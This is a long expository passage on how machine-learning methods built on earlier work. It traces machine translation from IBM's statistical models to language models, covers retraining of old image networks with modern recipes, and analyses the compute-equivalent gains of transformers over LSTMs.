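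The translation model learned from parallel text, which consists of documents paired with their translations. IBM used nearly two million sentence pairs from the records of the Canadian parliament. The records do not mark which sentences correspond, so the group first matched them statistically by length. The translation program still had to work out which words correspond within each pair, known as the word alignment. Suppose there are only two pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first, the program treats "maison" as equally likely to go with "the" or "house". It then adds up these guesses for each English word. "Maison" accounts for half the total for "house", but only a quarter of the total for "the", which occurs in both pairs. In the next round, the probability that "maison" goes with "house" is ½ ÷ (½ + ¼), or two thirds, and it keeps rising with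 further rounds.

The basic idea was about forty years old. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had suggested in 1949 that translation might resemble code-breaking, but he lacked large collections of digitized parallel text and computers that could process them.

IBM's group discarded the grammars and translation rules that earlier researchers had written. It mostly reused work from outside machine translation, namely mathematics from speech recognition and the work of parliamentary translators. In US government tests in the early 1990s, IBM's output read more smoothly than Systran's but conveyed less of the meaning. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) says that statistical translation was the key algorithm of Google Translate at its launch in 2006. Google still used Systran for most languages until 2007. The change took nearly twenty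 years and is the strongest example of starting over within machine translation.

### Phrase tables and BLEU

Google's system translated phrases rather than single words. Word-by-word translation turns "pomme de terre" into "apple of earth", whereas a phrase table pairs the whole expression with "potato" and gives the pairing a probability. Researchers filled these tables by running IBM-style word alignment over parallel text and extracting the groups of words that lined up. They stopped using single words as the unit of translation but kept the data, the alignment programs and the language models.

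They had also gained a cheap test. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, which compares a machine's output with a human reference translation. It calculates the share of single words, word pairs, triples and groups of four in the output that also occur in the reference, and combines them:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. If the output is "the blue house is big" and the reference is "the blue house is large", the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their product is 0.2, and its fourth root is about 0.67. One harmless synonym therefore lowers the BLEU score by a third, but over thousands of sentences such errors partly even out. With BLEU, researchers could compare two systems in minutes instead of paying people to read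 the output.

### Neural translation

Phrase-based systems had separate components for phrases, word order and fluent English, whereas neural translation trains a single network to do everything. In early versions, the network encoded the whole source sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck.

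Their solution was attention. Before producing each word, the network gives every position in the source sentence a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For the word "blue", it might give 0.05 to "la", 0.15 to "maison" and 0.8 to "bleue". It then takes the weighted average of the numbers that represent those positions and uses this to choose the next word. The weights serve much the same purpose as IBM's alignment probabilities, except that the network learns them by backpropagation along with everything else. Bahdanau and colleagues called the result a soft alignment. Their system used none of the old alignment software, but it still had to work out which source words matter for each output word. The transformer later used attention as its main mechanism.

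On English to French, their system performed about as well as a phrase-based one. Two years later, Google had a neural system that was clearly better. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that it made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based system when human raters compared their translations of isolated simple sentences. Le and Schuster reported error reductions of more than 55% to 85% for several major language pairs, on sentences sampled from Wikipedia and news sites. Google moved all its Chinese-to-English translation to the new system at once.

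Phrase tables and reordering models, the product of more than a decade of engineering, were soon obsolete. Parallel text, test sets and BLEU carried over unchanged. Without them, Bahdanau and colleagues could not have trained their network or shown so quickly that it had caught up with the older systems. The change was fast, but the idea was older. In 1997 Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco proposed a network that encoded a sentence and decoded it into another language, when computers were far too slow for useful results.

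Google's researchers raised their system's BLEU scores by using reinforcement learning to optimize for them directly, but human raters saw no improvement in the translations.

### Language models take over

Large language models have since overtaken programs built only for translation. The main public comparison is the yearly evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submissions used language models, usually fine-tuned for translation. Professional annotators judged the output for 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, beat the other systems in 14 pairs, while human translations were in the top group in only six.

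General-purpose models also did well at WMT26. In the human evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average rank of 4.8 across language pairs, ahead of Alibaba's translation model Qwen-MT-Lumen at 6.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 8.6, according to figures collected in *Best LLM for translation* (LLM Reference, 2026). Newer models do better. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) used two language models to score translations of the WMT26 test texts out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89, and Microsoft's commercial translation service scored 67.

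Specialised translation models still exist. Tencent's model uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time and scored 86 on the same texts. But it is a language model too, so specialised translation has also moved to the newer method.

Counting matching words, which IBM introduced more than twenty years ago, is still a reasonable way to rank translation systems, but it falls further behind newer methods when comparing translations of individual passages. Tencent's team also lists how well automatic measures agreed with the human ratings at WMT26. For ranking whole systems, a variant of BLEU, the word-matching measure, scored 0.885, and the best language-model judge scored 0.924. For individual passages, the scores were 0.566 and 0.744.

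BLEU assumes that the human reference translation is better than the machine's output, which is no longer reliably true. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that annotators ranked a human reference first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The WMT (2026) organisers no longer rely on translations that people write from scratch. Any references they supply are machine translations that people have corrected or a program has selected.

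### What each change discarded

| Change | Discarded | Kept | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to statistics, about 1988 to 2007 | Grammars and translation rules | Little from earlier translation research | Digital parallel text, compute |
| Words to phrases, about 2000 | Single words as the unit | Parallel text, alignment programs, language models | A way to learn phrase pairs |
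| Phrases to neural networks, 2014 to 2016 | Phrase tables, reordering models | Parallel text, BLEU, test sets, the idea of alignment | Compute, attention |
| Neural translators to language models, from about 2022 | Separate translation models, for many uses | Transformers, parallel text for fine-tuning, WMT's tests | More text and compute |

Researchers also carried over from one method to the next. Philipp Koehn, who helped develop phrase-based translation, organised the first WMT evaluation with Christof Monz in 2006. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* still lists both among the organisers twenty years later. By then, two further methods had replaced the one they began with.

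Only the change from rules to statistics looks like starting over. Later changes replaced the central component, but the field kept its data, tests and people. Before IBM's work, translation researchers had put their knowledge into grammars, which only a rule-based program could use. Afterwards they put much of it into parallel text and shared tests, which any method that learns from examples can use. Expert systems had nothing comparable. McDermott's rules described the VAX in a form that only his kind of program could run.

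Researchers still build rule-based translators for languages with few speakers, which often have good dictionaries but little digital text. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes one for Polish and Silesian, with 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammar rules, some of them taken from a pre-1904 dictionary. Phrase-based translation is also still used for similar languages. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) uses it for the first study of translation into and out of Pnar, an Austroasiatic language.

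Other researchers give the old resources to language models. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) puts dictionary entries and grammar rules in the prompt, with instructions to work out each word's meaning, then the syntax, then the meaning of the whole sentence. A rule-based program of the 1960s would have followed much the same steps.

*Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt* (Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) measured how much rule-based tools improve the translations of a language model with 27 billion weights. The model translated 68 sentences each from Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt into English. An expert accepted 13 of the 272 translations when the model worked alone, 43 when the prompt included word analyses and dictionary entries, and 55 when the model could look words up itself.

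Most of the gain came from the dictionaries. The Udmurt dictionary has no English translations, and for that language the analyses in the prompt brought no improvement. The grammatical software was still useful because it reduces each inflected word to its dictionary form. Even with this help, four out of five translations were wrong, so the old resources can supplement the new method but are far from replacing it.

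## Old image networks retrained with later methods

The history of translation shows what researchers kept when they changed methods, but not how much each part helped. Image recognition allows a more direct test, because researchers can train an old network, with its design unchanged, using techniques that people later developed for other networks. If those techniques only suited the networks they were developed for, the old one would hardly improve.

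The best-known tests date from 2020 to 2022, and all the networks in them learn by backpropagation from labelled pictures. The tests can therefore measure how far progress carries over within deep learning, but not whether it would carry over to a method that learns in some other way.

### LeCun's digit reader

The network that LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 pictures of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt it. He believed the original pictures were lost, so he took digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the same size. He also had to guess some details the 1989 paper left out, such as some of the connections between units. His copy made fewer mistakes than the original, so the copy is the fair baseline for measuring later gains.

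Karpathy then modernised the network step by step, keeping each change as he added the next:

| Version | Passes through the training pictures | Mistakes on 2,007 test pictures | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| New loss function | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Shifted pictures | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
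| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

The 1989 network had one output per digit. Training reduced the squared distance between the outputs and their targets, which were +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy turned the outputs into probabilities and trained the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the right digit's probability, the same formula as for pretraining loss. The network then got every training picture right but did slightly worse on the test, because it was memorising the training pictures.

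AdamW adapts the step size for each weight using running averages of its recent gradients. Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel made them harder to memorise, and so did dropout. Rectified units made little difference on their own. Karpathy eliminated 50 mistakes in total, 29 of them by shifting the pictures, although the shares would probably have been different if he had made the changes in another order.

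He also trained both copies on 50,000 pictures instead of 7,291. The unmodernised copy then made 54 mistakes, 28 fewer than before, and the modernised one made 24, only 8 fewer, so the gains from better methods and more data partly overlapped.

The original training took three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He estimated that the modernised version, with its extra training passes, would have needed almost 12 days in 1989. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes his improvement as needing no additional compute, which is true of running the finished network but not of training it. Still, a 12-day run was possible in 1989, so researchers who knew the later methods could have avoided more than half of the network's mistakes with the hardware and roughly the data of the time.

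Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. A tiny transformer with about as many weights as the old network did worse, and he thought several standard parts of modern networks only become useful in much larger ones. Improving the results further would have required a more powerful computer.

Some of these techniques could still be useful if researchers stopped using backpropagation. Any method that learns from examples can use shifted pictures, and researchers were already training support vector machines on them in the 1990s. AdamW, however, would be useless without backpropagation because it works on the gradients that backpropagation calculates.

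### A 2015 design with 2021 training

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual networks, or ResNets, in 2015. Each block of layers adds its result to its input:

y = x + F(x)

A residual block adds its input x to the output of its layers, F(x), giving y = x + F(x). The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), so the error signal gets through the block even where F′(x) is close to zero. This made it practical to train networks with 50 or even 200 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

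In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) looked for a better way to train ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, without changing the network itself. Its accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the first guess, had been 75.3% in 2015 and 76.1% in a widely used later version. Their best training recipe raised it to 80.4%. The recipe includes blending pairs of pictures, pasting part of one picture into another and randomly skipping blocks of the network during training.

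That recipe also makes 600 passes through the pictures instead of 90, but longer training explains only some of the gain. Of the three new recipes, the one that needs the least computation makes 100 passes over smaller pictures, 160 pixels wide instead of 224. It takes a little over half as much computation as the original training and still reached 78.1%.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) separated the effects of training and design in a 200-layer ResNet. Better training raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%. Training accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. Researchers often overlook the contribution of training because they usually introduce a new design together with new training methods, then compare it with the scores older designs got with older methods.

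The techniques depended on one another. Training for 350 passes instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points at first, because the network began to memorise its pictures. Dropout lowered it by another 0.3. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points once Bello and colleagues weakened weight decay, an older technique that discourages memorising by keeping weights small. Someone testing dropout alone on the old recipe might have concluded that it didn't work for older networks.

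A recipe can also fit one network better than another. Wightman and colleagues applied their best one, unadjusted, to about two dozen other designs. A 152-layer ResNet improved from 78.3% to 82.0%, but EfficientNet-B4, a 2019 design with its own carefully tuned recipe, fell from 82.9% to 81.6%. They also compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 was more accurate than DeiT-S when both used the recipe tuned for ResNet-50 (79.9% against 79.6%), but less accurate when both used the one tuned for DeiT-S (79.2% against 80.4%).

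The gains shrank on other tasks, too. When Wightman and colleagues took the retrained ResNet-50 and trained it further on five other image collections, its advantage over the widely used version fell from 4.3 points to at most 0.7. The older network already scored about 98% on some of these collections, which left little room for improvement. But the advantage was only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, where the older network scored 86.6%.

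### From transformers back to convolution

Vision transformers, which appeared in 2020, cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. These models soon overtook convolutional networks such as ResNet, and many researchers credited attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested this by making the design of a ResNet-50 more like that of Swin, a leading vision transformer, without adding attention. They called the result ConvNeXt.

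| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Training recipe similar to those of vision transformers | 78.8% |
| More of the blocks in the third stage | 79.4% |
| Picture cut into patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Separate filters for each channel, wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks widest in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3, earlier in each block | 80.6% |
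| Fewer activation functions (such as rectified units) | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of a different type | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |

The Swin model of the same size scored 81.3%. Later training methods accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points ConvNeXt gained, and no single design change added more than a point.

Much of the training recipe was first developed for convolutional networks. Researchers introduced random skipping of blocks in 2016 and the methods for blending and pasting pictures in 2017 and 2019, before vision transformers existed. The developers of vision transformers adopted these techniques, and Liu and colleagues then brought the combination back to a ResNet. Improvements made for an older design therefore helped a newer one, and this kind of transfer would matter if a new method replaced language models.

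Liu and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied each of the design changes in convolutional networks over the previous decade, but never all together.

Liu and colleagues cautioned that their step-by-step experiment was small and that vision transformers stood out mainly at large scale. But ConvNeXt also did well in their larger tests, reaching 87.8% accuracy after training on 14 million additional pictures. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures and matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets. Their best network reached 90.4%. Much of the new design's apparent advantage therefore came from training methods, data and compute, which worked with either design.

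### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

Researchers can also measure accumulated improvement by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the number of operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through them. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, chips following Moore's law would have become about 11 times more efficient.

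A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old one. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in the series, reached AlexNet's accuracy in 4 passes instead of 90 and needed half as much calculation per pass, for a gain of 44. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more than twice as much calculation per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes, for a gain of 4.3.

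Later networks in the series reused parts of earlier ones. Hernandez and Brown attribute some of the efficiency gain to residual connections and to batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range. ShuffleNet, one of the efficient networks, learned nothing when they tried to train it without batch normalisation. But they did not remove the other parts one at a time, so their list of causes is partly judgement. Some of the gain also came from choosing a suitable network size. Shrinking a ResNet-50 more than halved the compute it needed to match AlexNet.

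The figure of 44 is also less exact than it looks. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on how hard the accuracy threshold was. Using a statistical model of published results, they estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 650, while halving every 25 months would reduce it by a factor of about 10.

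Part of the difficulty is that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Transformers did badly at the size of LeCun's digit reader and very well on large image datasets, so a single factor can't describe both cases. The same problem affects efficiency estimates for language models.

### Recent tests

Researchers have since run similar experiments on other kinds of network. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. GANs were the leading image generators until around 2021, when they were overtaken by diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues rebuilt StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2019, with newer parts. They scored it by FID, which measures how much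 the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, which worsened its score on pictures of faces from 7.52 to 12.46 (lower is better). A more stable loss function then improved the score to 11.65, ResNet-style blocks to 9.95, and two ideas from ConvNeXt to 7.05, with about the same number of weights as StyleGAN2. After full training, the new network scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needs 200 steps per picture. They left out ConvNeXt's large filters and its smoother version of the rectified linear unit because both made the results slightly worse. They had not yet tested the design on large-scale image generation from text.

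Normalizing flows, which turn noise into pictures through reversible steps, have had a similar revival. Interest in them declined around 2021 and 2022, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), until a team at Apple built one out of transformer blocks. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reports that this version easily beat the previous best results for estimating the probability of pictures.

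Training methods make a large difference even when a network's design stays the same. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a modern training recipe raised the accuracy of vision transformers by 6 to 15 points on three small image datasets. Residual connections, a technique from image networks, also help outside image recognition. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) reports that removing them from an older type of graph network, which learns from linked items, cut its accuracy by about 16% on one dataset.

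Newer designs don't always outperform older ones when both are trained on the same data. ModernBERT's developers had reported better results on several tests than DeBERTaV3, an older transformer for analysing text. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) trained ModernBERT on the same French text as a model with DeBERTaV3's design. The older design learned more from the same amount of text and scored higher overall, while ModernBERT's main advantage was speed.

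Comparisons with stored scores can be even more misleading. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) first measured gains against accuracies stored in a library of trained models, then retrained those models for a fairer comparison. On average, only about a fifth of each apparent gain remained, and one gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 points. These figures come from a single training setup, but an old network with a poor score may often just need better training.

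## The replacement of recurrent networks by the transformer

When researchers retrained old image networks with later methods, much of the apparent advantage of newer designs disappeared. Language models are harder to reconcile with the view that progress builds up in small, reusable steps. The transformer began to replace the leading recurrent networks in 2017, and the most detailed experiments so far suggest that this one change accounts for most of the efficiency gained from new methods between 2012 and 2023.

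### How an LSTM reads a sentence

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. In the simplest version every update overwrites much of the summary, so early words fade quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate memory with adjustable gates. In its standard form, each number c in the memory changes at word t as follows:

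c_t = f × c_(t−1) + i × g

Here g is new information from the current word. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i sets how much of the new information goes in. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the network calculates them from the current word and its own previous output.

In the sentence "The keys that I left on the table are missing," a network has to retain the fact that "keys" is plural across six words to predict "are" rather than "is". If it stores this as 0.9 and the input gate stays closed, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves a value of 0.85 at the verb, while a forget gate of 0.5 leaves 0.014. During training, the error signal travels back through the same multiplications, so a gate near 1 also preserves that signal. Residual connections later did something similar for deep image networks.

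This design is slow because the memory after word 50 depends on the memory after word 49, so a chip can't start on one word until it has finished the one before. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave this as a main reason for dropping recurrence.

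### How a transformer reads it

A transformer processes all the words together. From each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what the word needs from the others, the key for what it offers, and the value for the information it passes on. The network compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. As in the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, it then turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average, here of the values:

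attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence, and d is the length of a key. Suppose d is 4 and the query for "are" scores 6 with "keys", 2 with "table" and 0 with "left". Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e to each of these numbers and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Most of what "are" receives therefore comes from "keys", however many words lie between them.

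The attention calculations for one word don't have to wait for those of the previous word, so a chip can do them all in a few large matrix multiplications. But attention alone ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to the numbers representing each word to mark its position. In each layer, they ran eight attention calculations, called heads, side by side, followed by a small ordinary network that processes each position separately.

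The number of operations in attention grows with the square of the text's length. For n words, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With d at 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 words, and ten times as many for a text of 5,120 words.

### What the transformer kept

Most of the transformer's parts came from earlier networks, many of them recurrent.

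| Part | Where it came from | What it does in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Recurrent translation systems, 2014 | Separates reading from writing |
| Attention | Recurrent translation systems, 2014 | Connects the words |
| Adam optimizer | 2014 | Adapts the step size for each weight |
| Residual connections | Image networks, 2015 | Let the error signal through many layers |
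| Layer normalisation | 2016, largely for recurrent networks | Keeps values in a steady range |
| Dropout | Image networks, 2012 | Reduces memorising |
| Subword tokens | Translation, 2015 and 2016 | Split rare words into common fragments |

The training text, the test sentences and the BLEU score came from translation research too. Attention had also been used without recurrence before. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed the idea behind the transformer, had co-written a 2016 paper on a model that compared sentences this way.

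Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent layers, along with their gates and the special methods for training a network through time. Nobody could transfer the weights of a trained LSTM to the new models, so they started from random weights.

The transformer outperformed recurrent networks at translation from the start. The smaller of two transformers scored 27.3 BLEU on English to German after 12 hours of training on eight graphics chips. Google's best recurrent system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.3 with about 55 times as much compute. On English to French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the 39.9 of Google's single recurrent network, but the larger one scored 41.8.

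The transformer's inherited parts were as important as some of its new ones. Removing dropout, an older technique, lowered the translation score on a development set by 1.2 points, while reducing the new multi-head attention from eight heads to one lowered it by 0.9.

The transformer replaced one central component of existing deep learning systems, so the field did not have to start over. It came three years after researchers first used attention in machine translation. In the meantime, they had mainly lacked the insight that attention could work without recurrence, and chips suited to parallel computation.

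### Why the gain grows with scale

The compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement such as the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. It is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. Researchers long treated this factor as fixed for each method, but it isn't if the improvement depends on scale.

The reason lies in how loss falls during pretraining. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same percentage. Let the old method's reducible loss be a·C^(−α) and the new one's b·C^(−β). The gain follows in three steps:

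1. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old one, so that b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α).
2. Solve for C′, which gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β).
3. Divide C by C′. The gain is (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β).

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted such curves to small language models. For LSTMs they found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and for modern transformers b = 86.2 and β = 0.093. Tenfold more compute therefore cuts the reducible loss of an LSTM by 14% and that of a transformer by 19%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

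| Compute for the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute for an equally good transformer (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 93 |

The transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, even though neither design changes. The gain also depends on which model's compute we hold fixed. At 10^18 FLOP, it is 26 if we fix the LSTM's compute but about 90 if we fix the transformer's, because the matching LSTM is much larger. Historical comparisons usually start from the newer model's compute, so they give the higher number.

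If the curves are extended to lower compute, they cross at around 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. That is outside the range of the experiments, but it fits Karpathy's finding that a tiny transformer did worse than LeCun's digit reader.

### The estimate of 22,000

Before these experiments, researchers usually measured algorithmic progress by comparing published models. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected the size, training data and loss on standard texts of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying model size and data by a factor that grows at a constant yearly rate, and looked for the rate that best fit the losses.

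On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times, a figure Gundlach and colleagues quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues themselves called the extrapolation naive. They found no gain that large between any models in their data and warned that some improvements might only work at certain scales.

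"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times more compute, with a range of 3.3 to 46. However, its formula used the same exponents for transformers and older networks, so it could barely capture a gain that grows with compute. Hernandez and Brown had earlier compared the two directly on English-to-French translation and found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a recurrent system from 2014.

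Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found that these estimates can be biased because developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. A company with better methods may need less data. A statistical model that doesn't account for the quality of those methods then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the error is reversed. In one of Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

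Experiments with fixed methods had given an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' model gave about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so their rate may be about nine times too high. If the rate were too high by this much throughout the estimate, the gain of 22,000 would shrink to its ninth root, about 3.

Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the exponents could differ for other reasons, and a total of 3 is hard to reconcile with the larger gains that experiments find even in tiny models. But Anson Ho accepted the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, partly because of better data.

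### Taking the transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training their own models. They started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
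| Marking positions by rotating queries and keys | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

The next experiment used a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position marking and learning-rate schedule. If the gains from changing each of these were independent, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. With the switch from LSTMs included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the two measured gains to 2.7 and 5.9, so it is uncertain how much the gains overlap, but both results are still below the predictions.

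Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tests each old part this way will overrate every new one. Bello and colleagues found the same kind of dependence when dropout helped a ResNet only after they had weakened another technique.

Researchers trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on text from the web to see how the gains change with scale, tuning the learning rate for each design. The retro transformer, which lacks later refinements, had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The choice of optimizer made little difference to the exponent. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore made the scaling curve steeper, while later refinements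 to the transformer lowered the curve slightly.

### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent improvement in their account needed no new component. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words).

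In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. Under their rule, a model trained with 100 times as much compute should be about 29 times larger but see only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, so each should increase about tenfold for the same increase in compute. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

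Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule. It gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree. The gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and about 18-fold at 10^24. These gains apply only if developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and it's unclear how many did.

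Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models it was based on. Developers could correct the rule without discarding any software, data or chips, but they needed experiments with larger models to discover the error.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 and added an estimate, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide each layer into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token.

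| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on this measure. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, improved tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap.

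If this account is right, progress in language models has compounded in a narrower sense than a reader might infer from the figure of 22,000. Researchers found one design that made better use of additional compute and then bought more compute every year, rather than finding thousands of small improvements that each multiplied the last.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results to illustrate how much the gain depends on growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold along the actual path of rising compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that smaller gain came from the transformer.

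The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design, its methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. They would show no improvement relative to an ordinary transformer, because they would remain twice as efficient as that baseline. Forethought adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts probably isn't a constant factor of 2, since two other studies found 7-fold and 20-fold gains that grew with compute.

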